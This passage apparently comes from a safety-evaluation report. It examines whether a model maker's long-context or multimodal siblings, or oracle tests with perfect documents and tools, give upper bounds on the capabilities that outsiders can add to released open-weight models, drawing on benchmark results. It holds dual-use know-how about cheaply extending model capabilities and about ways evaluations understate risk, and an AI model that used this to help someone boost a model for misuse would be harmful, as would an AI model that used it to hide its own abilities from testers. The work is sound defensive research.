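| Mistral Nemo 12B | 55.9 | 49.2 | 38.4 | 28.7 | 25.7 |

Mistral's models lead by more than five points at 8K, but the retrofit leads by about 20 at 128K. This time the retrofit also leads on RULER at 128K, where Gao and colleagues measured 78.9 for MegaBeam and 22.7 for Mistral Nemo.

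A drop as steep as Ministral's between 32K and 64K suggests that something had broken, either in the model or in the software that ran it. A developer could have noticed this without comparing the model with a retrofit. If a sibling's score collapses as inputs get longer, the developer learns how well that sibling handles long inputs, but very little about how well another version could. It would be sensible to accept a sibling as a proxy only at lengths where its score has barely fallen on tasks it does easily at 8K, such as recall.

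### Llama 3.1: extending the sibling itself

A maker's long-context sibling model also has a limited context window, and outsiders can extend a model beyond that limit. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Nvidia, extended Llama 3.1 8B to build UltraLong, in versions with windows of one, two and four million tokens. They trained each version on 1 billion tokens of long-context data, which took 5 to 13 hours on 256 H100 chips, and instruction-tuned it for about half an hour. They kept the training short so that the model would gain the longer window while losing little of its other abilities.

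The one-million-token version was compared with the other members of the Llama family. Each RULER and LV-Eval figure is an average over all lengths up to the one shown.

| Model | RULER, to 128K | RULER, to 1M | LV-Eval, to 128K | InfiniteBench | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 61.5 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 8B | 82.4 | 77.8 | 14.1 | 28.6 | 37.4 |
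| ProLong 8B | 88.9 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 40.8 |
| UltraLong 8B | 86.6 | 79.1 | 28.1 | 32.1 | 62.5 |

LV-Eval consists of questions about long documents. InfiniteBench has both real and artificial tasks, whose inputs average around 200K tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scores well above Gradient's 8B model on LV-Eval but not on InfiniteBench. Llama 3.1 8B is not a reliable upper-bound proxy for inputs over 128K tokens.

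The last column, which averages standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, looks more reassuring. ProLong and Gradient's model score far below their sibling, Llama 3.1 8B. On one programming test, ProLong scored 10.4 and the sibling 69.5. A model that can read a large codebase but can't program is of little use for hacking. If every context extension did this much damage, a sibling could score lower than the extended models on long-input tests and still be a good upper bound for dangerous tasks, which need both long-input reading and programming.

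But much of the damage probably came from the instruction tuning rather than the longer context window. Gao and colleagues trained the original Llama 3 8B on the public chat data they had used for ProLong, without extending its context. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 68.5 to 60.7, while ProLong scored 58.9, so the chat data accounts for most of the loss on that test. UltraLong, whose instruction data included mathematics and programming, kept its general ability, although it also started from a stronger model. A developer should expect a competent outsider to avoid the damage or repair it.

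### Why the maker's advantage is small

A small team could match Meta with a twentieth of the data partly because makers mostly extend context in the same way as outsiders. They train the model on shorter inputs first, then raise the base and continue training on longer ones. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model from Switzerland, describes taking the window from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps during the last stage of the model's initial training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives budgets of 20 billion to 800 billion tokens for this stage at different makers, and ProLong's 40 billion is within that range. A long-context sibling is therefore often just another context extension, made with more computing power but not necessarily a better method.

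The retrofits also had an advantage at 128K, the length where they won. That was the limit of Llama 3.1's window, while Gradient's model and ProLong had windows several times longer. To test whether this matters, Gao and colleagues took a model already trained at 64K and trained two copies on a further 4 billion tokens, one at 64K and one at 512K. On 64K inputs, the copy trained at 512K did better on all four kinds of task, with recall of 98.5 against 95.0. Their explanation is that a very long document contains many pairs of related passages 64K tokens apart, while a 64K document contains almost none.

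*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer family of models. The smallest, Trinity Nano, scored 0.38 on a retrieval test at 128K after training at that length, and 0.548 after training at 256K. A developer that wants to use a sibling model as an upper bound for retrofits at 128K should therefore train the sibling at 256K or more.

### When no sibling exists yet

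A sibling often comes out after the model it would stand in for. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) dates Llama 3, with its 8K window, to April 2024 and Llama 3.1 to July. *ChatQA 2* (2024) describes how outsiders extended Llama 3 from 8K to 128K with 8 billion tokens of training before Meta released Llama 3.1. A tester who relied on published siblings would have had nothing to test until July, when the retrofit already existed.

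The maker can build a long-context sibling privately before the release. *Instella* (2025) shows that this is practical even for a small open model. AMD extended the context of a 3-billion-parameter model from 4K to 128K tokens in two stages of 20 billion tokens each, with a training length of 256K in the second. The data came from the ProLong team's published mixture. But a sibling made with a public recipe is about as good as what an outsider would make with it, so its score estimates the retrofit's score and isn't an upper bound. To get a bound, the maker would have to train for longer, try several recipes and keep the best result for each task, or add a safety margin.

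Extending a smaller model costs less, but it would also be a mistake to assume that the large one would behave the same way. The *Trinity* report found that larger models were easier to extend. Trinity Large scored 0.994 on the retrieval test at 256K, the length it was trained at, and 0.42 at one million tokens. Extending only Trinity Nano would have led a developer to expect much less of Trinity Large.

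### How far the evidence goes

These comparisons cover only two families of models, so they can't show how often a maker's long-context model fails as an upper bound. They are also a biased sample, since teams are more likely to publish an extension when it beats the maker's model.

More recent work extends newer models but mostly compares training recipes. *PolicyLong* (2026) extends Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B from 32K to 128K with 4 billion training tokens and still uses RULER and HELMET to compare recipes. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) extends Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3-7B to 256K with 20 billion training tokens each. These papers show that a small amount of training can still give recent models a long context window. They do not settle whether the models' makers could have used their own sibling models to set an upper bound on the result.

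None of the tests above measures a dangerous ability. Hsieh and colleagues say they could not verify that RULER's tasks reflect realistic ones, and they recommend the benchmark only as a convenient check. HELMET's tasks are more realistic, but summarising a legal document is very different from finding a flaw in a large program or planning an attack over several days. Long context could matter more for these dangerous tasks than it does on HELMET, or it could hardly matter at all.

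The nearest evidence on multi-step computer work suggests that a longer context window has a small effect, at least for one model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks by typing commands, and found that the standard window of 40,960 tokens gave slightly better results than a longer one. Most of the training examples already fitted into 32,768 tokens, and the longer examples tended to be of poor quality. For tasks that fit into the released model's window, a long-context sibling adds little to an ordinary test. A developer should first find out which of its dangerous-capability tasks exceed that window, and use the sibling for those.

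## Vision added to text-only models, compared with natively multimodal ones

The natural proxy for a vision retrofit is a multimodal sibling, just as a long-context sibling is for a context extension. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow an unusually direct comparison. Alibaba released them as text-only models in April 2025, outsiders added vision in several ways, and Alibaba later published its own vision versions. On a common exam with pictures, Alibaba's 8B vision model scored 11 points higher than a cheaply trained adapter on the same text model, about the same as one outside group's fully retrained version, and four points lower than another's.

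### How an adapter joins an encoder to a language model

In the cheapest kind of vision retrofit, the builder trains only the adapter and freezes the weights of the encoder and the language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors. The encoder of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, produces one vector for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 448 by 392 pixels gives 16 × 14 = 224 vectors. The adapter converts each vector separately to the length that the language model uses for words. The software then inserts the converted vectors among the word vectors of the question, where the picture belongs, and the language model processes the whole sequence as it would text.

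The builder trains the adapter on pictures paired with questions and known answers. The training software measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer, works backwards through the language model to find how each number in the adapter affected it, and then adjusts only the adapter.

The language model contributes little to visual perception. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell objects from background using only the adapter's output. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using all 78 layers of the language model as well raised the score by at most 0.03. A builder with a better encoder could therefore probably make a better retrofit, which is one reason a bound needs a date.

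### The Baseten experiment

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues at Baseten reported testing this method on a very large language model, the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. They kept GLM-5.2 frozen and connected it to the encoder (about 400 million parameters) from Kimi K2.6 through an adapter with 50 million parameters.

Lee and colleagues started from Kimi K2.6's existing adapter, which produced vectors for Kimi's language model. Using the words that Kimi and the target model had in common, they fitted a formula that converts Kimi's word vectors into the target's, and built it into the adapter. The fit takes minutes on one chip but provides only a rough starting point. With Qwen3 as the target, the squared error was 77–89% of the total squared length of the vectors.

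The first of two training stages used 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, wrote the questions and answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 16,384 competition mathematics problems, each shown only as a picture. It restored the step-by-step reasoning that the first stage had suppressed.

The experiments on seven language models used about 4,800 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 1,060 hours on newer chips, not counting preliminary and failed runs. At the $2.50 an hour assumed for ProLong, the H100 time would cost about $12,000.

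Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra on three benchmarks. MMMU has university-level questions from many subjects, with pictures, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version with more answer choices. BLINK tests perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. They also ran each test without the images as a blind control.

| Test | Chance | GLM-5.2 blind | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron blind | Nemotron with images |
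|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The margins of error are two to three points. An adapter with the same design and training gave GLM-5.3 a larger gain on MMMU-Pro, from 41.9 to 62.9.

Lee and colleagues concluded from the two models' nearly identical MMMU-Pro scores that the limit is the task, not the language model. The GLM-5.3 result casts doubt on this, although its generation settings were slightly different. The scores of models that learned vision more thoroughly also cast doubt on it. Alibaba's 8B vision model scored 60.4 on MMMU-Pro, higher than GLM-5.2 with an adapter, which is about ninety times its size.

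GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing when a question had several images. In 44.5% of these cases, it produced no answer that the scoring software could read, so the software substituted a random guess. Formatting alone doesn't explain the small gain. If the guesses were right at the chance rate, GLM-5.2 got about 42% of the remaining questions right, only a few points above its blind score.

Lee and colleagues explain that the training data never showed two images together, and conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge at any model size. But Nemotron gained nearly nine points on the same tasks, even though 30% of its answers were unreadable. By the same calculation, about 51% of its readable answers were correct. A developer therefore can't assume that every retrofit would share GLM-5.2's weakness.

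### Why a first attempt understates what a retrofit can do

Lee and colleagues then trained the GLM-5.2 adapter further on single tasks, with 1,000 examples for each. Across nine BLINK tasks, the score on the trained task rose by 16 points on average. Visual correspondence, in which the model must find the same point in two pictures, improved most, from 26.2 to 56.4. Visual similarity rose from 57.8 to 84.4, and counting only from 40.0 to 45.8. Scores on the other 13 tasks usually rose slightly too.

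For this experiment, the researchers pasted each question's images into one picture and compared the probabilities of the answer choices, so the model always gave an answer. Each result comes from a single run, but several of the largest gains were on tasks that involve comparing pictures, where the general adapter had looked almost useless. Someone with a particular harmful use in mind could collect a thousand examples with little difficulty.

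A developer that builds its own adapter to estimate the risk can also stop training too early. When Lee and colleagues trained adapters for four Qwen3 models, the error plateaued for hundreds of steps before falling sharply. The drop came around step 700 of 2,048 for the 8B and 14B models, and around step 1,100 for the 32B model. A test at step 600 would have made the method look much weaker than it was.

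Leaving out the second stage, reinforcement learning, can have a similar effect. The adapter for Qwen3-8B scored 51.8 on MMMU before this stage and 63.0 after it. The 32B model's score hardly changed, so a developer could not have predicted the gain for one size from the other.

### Several retrofits of the same text models

Full retraining changes the language model and the encoder as well as the adapter. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) describes how a group at Shanghai AI Laboratory did this to the whole Qwen3 family. They trained all the parameters on about 250 billion tokens of mixed text and images, then on 130 billion tokens of higher-quality conversations, and finished with reinforcement learning.

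*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the scores of Alibaba's own vision models. Each comes in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "instruct" version, which does not. These are the MMMU scores:

| Qwen3 text model | Frozen, with adapter | InternVL3.5 (outside group) | Qwen3-VL, thinking | Qwen3-VL, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.1 | 66.6 | 70.8 | 67.4 |
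| 8B | 63.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| 32B | 64.2 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| 235B | – | 77.7 | 80.6 | 78.7 |

The thinking version of the sibling scores highest in every row, 11 to 22 points above the adapters but only about one point above InternVL3.5 at 8B and 32B. A developer that had tested only the instruct version would have set the bound too low at both sizes.

The three groups ran their tests differently, so a one-point gap between their results is too small to be meaningful. For example, Wang and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.7 on MMMU, while the Qwen3-VL report lists the same model at 81.7. Lee and colleagues cut off the Qwen3 adapters' answers at 6,144 tokens, which probably lowered their scores, since these models often reason for longer than that. A better protocol would probably shrink the adapters' deficit, but the deficit is large enough that some of it would probably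 remain.

### How the "native" sibling learned to see

Qwen3-VL uses the same Qwen3 text model that the outsiders used, and its encoder started as SigLIP-2, a published one, so the sibling's lead over the adapters is hard to attribute to native multimodality. Alibaba first trained only the connection between the two, on 67 billion tokens. It then trained all the parameters on about 2.1 trillion more, and finished with reasoning examples, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning.

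Qwen3-VL is therefore a vision retrofit made by the model's own developer with a larger budget. The word "native" doesn't reliably indicate how a model was made. Wang and colleagues call their first stage native pre-training, although it also starts from finished text models. A developer choosing a multimodal sibling as a proxy should check its training recipe, as with a long-context sibling.

With enough training, an outsider can even outperform the maker's sibling. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company StepFun retrained Qwen3-8B with a much larger encoder, of 1.8 billion parameters. StepFun trained the whole system on 1.2 trillion tokens of text and images, then on 226 billion tokens of reasoning examples written by its own strongest model, and then ran 1,400 rounds of reinforcement learning. The result scored 78.1 on MMMU, four points above Alibaba's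 8B sibling and level with its 32B one. It scored 80.1 when it combined several parallel attempts at each question.

Whether this counts as a bound violation depends on the budget in the claim. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²² operations for InternVL3.5's 8B model with 380 billion tokens. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 13,500 hours, costing $34,000 at $2.50 an hour. The same calculation for StepFun's model gives more than $120,000 for the language model alone, and the large encoder would add a good deal to that.

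These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, data collection, salaries and failed runs. On computing costs alone, a bound stated for $100,000 and twelve months would cover InternVL3.5 but not StepFun's model, which was published within the time limit, nine months after Qwen3's release, but exceeded the budget. A developer worried about retrofits by a company or a state would need to state a larger budget, and Alibaba's 8B sibling would then have been too weak a proxy.

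Qwen3 vision models did not yet exist when Alibaba released the Qwen3 text models. The published sibling was Qwen2.5-VL, from the previous generation. Wang and colleagues list its small version at 55.0 on MMMU, 18 points below the score they got from Qwen3-8B four months after that model's release. Even the frozen-model adapter later beat the small Qwen2.5-VL by eight points. A proxy's underlying competence should be no weaker than the released model's, and Qwen2.5-VL failed this condition because Qwen3 reasoned much better than the models before it.

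### A retrofit of gpt-oss within weeks

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI counted the models' lack of vision as a small protection against misuse in the laboratory. OpenAI released the models in early August 2025, and before the end of the month Wang and colleagues had published a version of the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, with vision added through their own 300-million-parameter encoder.

OpenAI had no open vision model of that size, but in the same week it released GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the closed GPT-5 family. OpenAI has not published GPT-5 nano's size, so the model is only a loose match. Most of the scores below come from Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 nano's score on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms seen in videos, is the better of the two given in the Qwen3-VL report.

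| Test | gpt-oss-20b with vision | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 72.6 | 72.6 | 81.8 |
| MathVista | 78.0 | 73.1 | 81.9 |
| MathVision | 53.0 | 59.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista | 56.8 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| Average of seven reasoning tests | 56.0 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| VSI-Bench | 60.1 | 27.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-5 nano would have been an upper bound on the retrofit's average score across the reasoning tests. The two models tied on MMMU, and the retrofit scored higher on MathVista. On VSI-Bench, the retrofit outscored GPT-5 nano by 33 points and GPT-5, OpenAI's best public model at the time, by 23. A model can be far stronger in general and still not provide an upper bound on a task its maker did not train it for.

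### Whether native training has an inherent advantage

So far, budget and recipe explain the differences between models better than the order in which the models learned text and vision. But none of the models compared learned both from the start, so such training might still reach a level no retrofit could.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments that bear on this more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, they trained 457 models from scratch on text and images together, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, and compared two designs. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image before the language model receives it, as in the retrofits above. Early fusion has no separate encoder, and image patches go almost directly into the same network as the words.

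The two designs performed about equally. Prediction error fell in proportion to C^(−0.0492) for early fusion and C^(−0.0494) for late fusion, where C is computing power, so ten times the computing power reduced the error by about 11% in both cases. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. After further training, 1.5B models averaged 47.6 on a set of image tasks with early fusion and 46.8 with late fusion. A retrofit's separate encoder is therefore not much of a handicap in itself.

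That comparison was between designs, and all of its models learned text and images together. In a smaller experiment on the order of training, Shukor and colleagues took a 1B text model that had already seen more than two trillion tokens and continued its training on text and images. They compared it with a model trained on both from the start. The native model began behind and caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it could need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images.

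Shukor and colleagues read this as favouring native training, because it reaches the same performance without first training a text model. Someone who downloads a text model doesn't have to do that training, so for them the same result favours the retrofit. The native model matched the retrofit in this experiment but did not clearly outperform it.

These models were small and used low-resolution images, and Shukor and colleagues mostly measured prediction error. They say it is unclear how far the findings apply to practical tasks or very large models. They also trained the language model in every case, so their results are not evidence that a frozen language model with an adapter can match a natively multimodal one. But a developer has little reason to expect that native training alone will keep a sibling model ahead of a text-only model fully retrained with vision.

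### When a multimodal sibling is an upper bound

A sibling model from the same generation looks like a credible upper bound on what lightweight adapters can achieve on general tasks. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL scored 60.4 against the adapters' 41.3 at 8B, and 68.1 against 43.4 at 32B, a wider lead than on MMMU. The evidence comes from one study with one encoder, but with gaps of 19 and 25 points, the adapters could improve a good deal and still score below Qwen3-VL.

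A full retraining leaves almost no gap between the retrofit and the proxy, because the outsider does what the maker did. Using a larger sibling as the proxy helps less than one might expect. With parallel attempts, StepFun's retrofit of the 8B model beat Alibaba's 32B sibling by two points on MMMU and fell half a point short of the 235B one. On MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams, it scored 76.0 and the 235B sibling scored 74.6. Parallel attempts are a form of scaffold, so the retrofit exceeded the bound partly for reasons other than vision. A developer can remove that difference by giving the sibling the same number of attempts.

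The sibling is least dependable as an upper bound on specialised tasks. The 241B version of InternVL3.5, built on Qwen3-235B, scored 69.5 on VSI-Bench, while the better version of Alibaba's sibling scored 62.7. Wang and colleagues had trained the retrofit on additional data for tasks in physical spaces. On MuirBench, a test with several images per question, the retrofit scored 47.5 and the sibling 80.1. An average over many tests would hide both results. Someone planning misuse needs the retrofit to be good at only one task, so the developer has to check the bound on that task.

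The developer can make the proxy stronger by training the sibling further on examples of the dangerous task, as an attacker would. The proxy also needs a safety margin. StepFun's four-point lead on MMMU suggests that a margin of one or two points would be too small, but one case isn't enough to determine how large it should be.

Lee and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks, and they note that this leaves open-ended use unmeasured. Working out from a photograph why an experiment failed is much closer to open-ended use. A sibling's exam lead over a retrofit might be larger or smaller on such tasks, but nobody has published a comparison.

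### Why tests with images need a blind control

GLM-5.2 scored 71.4 on MMMU with images and 63.6 without them, while guessing would have given 26.4. Text alone therefore accounted for 37 of the 45 points by which the model beat chance. On MMMU-Pro, which was designed to be harder to answer without images, text alone still accounted for two-thirds of the margin over chance. A developer that reported only the 71.4 would give a misleading idea of how well the model interprets images.

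The same problem would affect a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions about photographs of laboratory work, and 80 of them can be answered from the wording alone. The model gets 60 of those 80 right with or without the photographs. On the other 20, it gets 4 right by guessing without the photographs and 16 right with them. Its total rises only from 64 to 76, but its accuracy on the questions that depend on the photographs rises from 20% to 80%. If real laboratory work is mostly like those 20 questions, the total badly understates what a vision retrofit would add.

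A high blind score also means that a text-only model can already do much of what the test measures, so the lack of vision offers little protection on those tasks. That protection may be even smaller in practice, because a person can describe the photograph to the model in words.

Blind controls also help compare a sibling with a retrofit. If the sibling scores higher with images, the cause may be better vision or more subject knowledge. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 had almost the same blind score on MMMU-Pro, so the six-point difference in their scores with images probably reflects better use of the images. A developer needs this information to decide whether a sibling falls short on competence or on vision.

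Images can also make a model perform worse. On relative reflectance, a BLINK task about which of two surfaces is darker, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4 with the image and 42.5 without it. A user who noticed this would leave the image out, so for an upper bound, the developer should take the higher of the two scores on each task.

To run the control properly, the tester should remove the image, keep the wording and other settings the same, and report how many answers were unreadable in each condition. Lee and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3 with heavily corrupted images. With the strongest noise, its accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 62.7 to 41.3, about the level it reached with no image. This is good evidence that the gain came from the content of the images.

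A developer can also remove the questions that don't need their images. When Alibaba prepared reasoning examples for Qwen3-VL, it discarded mathematics problems that one of its text models could solve without the picture. A developer that filters a dangerous-capability test this way should not use the model under test as the filter. That would leave only questions the model got wrong without the images, either because they were hard for it or by chance, and its score on them without images would be too low.

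## Tests that hand the model a perfect tool or the right document

A developer without a suitable sibling model can run an oracle test on the released model itself, without training anything. The tester chooses a step that the missing ability would handle, such as finding the right document, supplies a perfect result for it by hand, and leaves the model to do the rest of the task.

### What a perfect input bounds

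Suppose a future search tool returns one document and the model then writes its answer. If the tester supplies the document with which the model does best, no tool of this kind can produce a higher score, because it can only return that document or a less useful one. This bound holds for any budget and at any date.

But it covers only retrofits that improve the search alone. In the invented three-step example, better planning was enough to break the bound from perfect perception. A retrofit can also break the bound by letting the model repeat steps, even if no single step improves. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks in one attempt with the perfect document, and 20% with the document a real tool finds. If the retrofit also lets the model check its answers reliably and try again, and the attempts are independent, the model solves 36% of tasks within two attempts and 59% within four.

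The same problem arises when a retrofit lets the model choose what to look for. In an oracle test, the tester decides in advance what the model needs. A model that can search for itself may find something else it needs, such as an error message that appears only when it runs the code.

### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

The best-documented violation comes from software repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The model receives one of these and some of the project's code, and writes a patch, which is a list of changes to specific lines. It succeeds if the patched software passes the project's own tests.

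The projects average 438,000 lines of code, too much for the models of the time to read, so a keyword search selected the files in the ordinary condition. In the oracle condition, Jimenez and colleagues gave the model the files that the real fix had edited. They also tried a version with only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. They warned that the edited files might not include everything a model needs to understand how the software will behave.

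The following year, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave models no files in advance. Their scaffold let a model search the project, open files, edit them and run code, and it showed the model the result of each action. These are the percentages of the 2,294 tasks solved:

| Condition | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 3.79 | 1.31 |
| Oracle, trimmed to the edited parts | 9.39 | 3.40 |
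| SWE-agent, no oracle | 10.46 | 12.47 |

With GPT-4, the agent solved more than three times as many tasks as the model had solved with perfect retrieval. This comparison is inexact because the ordinary and SWE-agent scores are for GPT-4 Turbo, while the oracle score may be for an older version. Claude 3 Opus gives a cleaner comparison, but the agent's lead there is only about 25 tasks, which could be chance. Even so, the oracle score was not above the agent's score for either model. Scores would probably have been even lower in the original oracle condition, which used whole files. Claude 2 solved 4.80% of tasks with whole files and 5.93% with the trimmed version.

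The violation was also cheap. Yang and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $4, and the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved cost $1.59 on average.

Yang and colleagues report that in successful attempts, the agent usually started by writing a short program to reproduce the bug or by searching for the faulty code. From about the fifth step on, it mostly alternated between editing the code and running it. In the oracle condition, a model had to write the whole patch in one go and never saw whether it worked.

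Many of those patches failed because they were malformed. In the trimmed oracle condition, the software could apply only 48% of Claude 3 Opus's patches and 49% of GPT-4's. If it could have applied them all, and the rest had succeeded at the same rate, Claude 3 Opus would have solved about 20% of tasks and GPT-4 about 7%. Bad formatting could therefore explain all of the violation with Claude 3 Opus, but not all of the one with GPT-4. As in a blind control, the tester should count malformed answers separately, because a retrofit can easily fix them.

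Most of the agent's advantage also came from steps other than finding the right code, which was the step that the oracle perfected. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of tasks with the full scaffold, 15.7% without the special search commands (though it could still search with ordinary shell commands), and 10.3% without the special editing command.

All these scores are very low by current standards. Most recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer problem statements and more reliable tests. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solves over 70% of them and calls the benchmark saturated. Verified is easier than the full set, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but task selection can't explain a rise this large.

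### Choosing which step to make perfect

Li and colleagues kept an agent's ability to edit and run code, and added one perfect piece of information at a time. On bug fixes in three benchmarks, the agent solved 23.2% of tasks without help, 37.1% when it knew exactly where to make the edit, and 67.3% when it had the tests that a correct fix must pass.

A developer who gave the model only perfect locations would therefore have set the bound 30 points lower than one who gave it perfect tests. Even imperfect tests may help more than perfect locations. When a stronger model wrote the tests for a weaker one, the weaker model's success rate rose by 19 to 28 points, depending on the benchmark. Perfect locations added 8 to 14 points on average, depending on the type of task, though on a different sample and mix of models.

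The oracle should supply only what a plausible retrofit would supply and leave the rest to the model. Li and colleagues also gave models perfect versions of five kinds of information at once, and every model they tested solved at least 97% of tasks. That result is almost useless as a bound, because it would put nearly any model over any threshold.

Testers also have to make sure that the oracle doesn't give away the answer. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote hints about each bug with access to the real fix. These hints raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 74.4% to 89.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 44.7% to 76.0% for the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B. Some of that gain may come from hints that reveal part of the solution, which a search tool couldn't find because nobody would have written it yet.

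In a control from the same study, models received hints that belonged to other tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 fell to 61.0% and Qwen3-Coder-30B to 40.2%, so the gains from the correct hints probably came from their content and not from the format of the prompt. The control also shows that bad help can be worse than none. An early version of a search tool may therefore lower a model's score and mislead the developer about what later versions will do.

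Even correct help can lower a score. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To measure how well an agent could perform if it always knew which files to change, the study gave an agent running Gemini 3 Pro the files that the kernel's developers had changed. The share of crashes the agent stopped fell from 75.0% without this help to 69.4% with it, so the assisted score was not an upper bound.

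The way Huang and colleagues measured success seems to explain this. An agent can stop a crash by skipping the faulty code, which breaks whatever that code was for. With the right files, the agent apparently did this less often, and the share of patches that matched the developers' own fix rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. A developer should therefore choose a measure that reflects the harm it is worried about and, as with images, use whichever score is higher, with or without the help.

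Being able to test its own work helped this agent more than knowing which files to look at. It stopped 75.0% of crashes when it could compile the kernel and check whether the crash came back, and 58.1% when it could not. An oracle that only identifies the right files does not cover this kind of ability.

Perfect localisation gives more consistent gains in systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps. *Beyond Localization* (2026) tested three such systems on the 300-task subset of SWE-bench. With perfect locations, they solved 121, 129 and 117 tasks, up from 84, 88 and 98. Each still failed more than half the tasks, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause. The systems also failed some tasks with perfect locations that they had solved without them.

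### Gold passages, real retrieval and long inputs

In question-answering research, a gold passage is one known to contain the answer. Giving the model a long input that probably includes the gold passage takes less work than finding it, but can lower the model's score. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved code in SWE-bench from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the average share of the right files in the input rose from 30% to 51%. But Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, apparently because the extra code distracted it. With only the right files, it solved 4.80% of the tasks.

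Models handle long inputs much better now, so the penalty is probably smaller. But a context extension or a better search tool could remove any that remains, so an upper bound should not include it.

An existing search tool is also a poor substitute for a gold passage. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) compares several real methods of finding the code to change, each followed by the same repair procedure with GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 26.8% of tasks with the weakest method, which found the right place in 54.3% of tasks, and 40.4% with the best, which found it in 76.5%. A developer who tested only the weakest method would have missed a gain of almost 14 points that needed no change to the model.

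Tests with gold passages can also overstate what a retrofit will achieve. Jimenez and colleagues trained an open model, SWE-Llama 13b, on examples that contained only the files to edit. It solved 3.97% of tasks in the oracle condition and 0.70% with ordinary retrieval. They suspect that the model had learned to edit every file it received, which works only if every file is the right one.

### Deep Ignorance: supplying the knowledge a model lacks

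The experiment on missing biological knowledge that Casper and colleagues describe comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could make an open model safer by keeping hazardous knowledge out of its training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that a filter had linked to biological threats, less than a tenth of the data.

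The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but far worse on questions about the removed subject. Even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, they still had much less knowledge of it than an unfiltered model.

The researchers then made an open-book test by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The closed-book version gave models only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version.

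This result is important for a developer choosing a proxy because heavy fine-tuning doesn't test what a model can do with a search tool. These models were safe under heavy fine-tuning, which looks like a severe test, but a search tool puts knowledge into the model's input, so the knowledge doesn't need to be in the weights. A developer can test this directly by supplying the right document, without building a search tool or guessing how good future ones will be.

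O'Brien and colleagues also tested a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Models with this defence scored poorly even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. A developer should therefore combine the two proxies, as in the invented example, because a model could score low on each test separately and still become dangerous when someone both fine-tunes it and gives it the right document.

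The study is limited because its models were small and its questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had the abstract, so a high score shows little more than reading comprehension. Real misuse would involve finding many documents, judging which to trust and working out what to do next. For tasks like that, the tester would have to supply everything an expert would consult and also let the model search for more. Otherwise, the test would have the same weakness as SWE-bench's oracle.

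O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with a search tool could simply read the documents. If so, the model may add little to the risk. A tester can measure this by comparing people who have both the documents and the model with people who have only the documents.

### Graded help in Cybench

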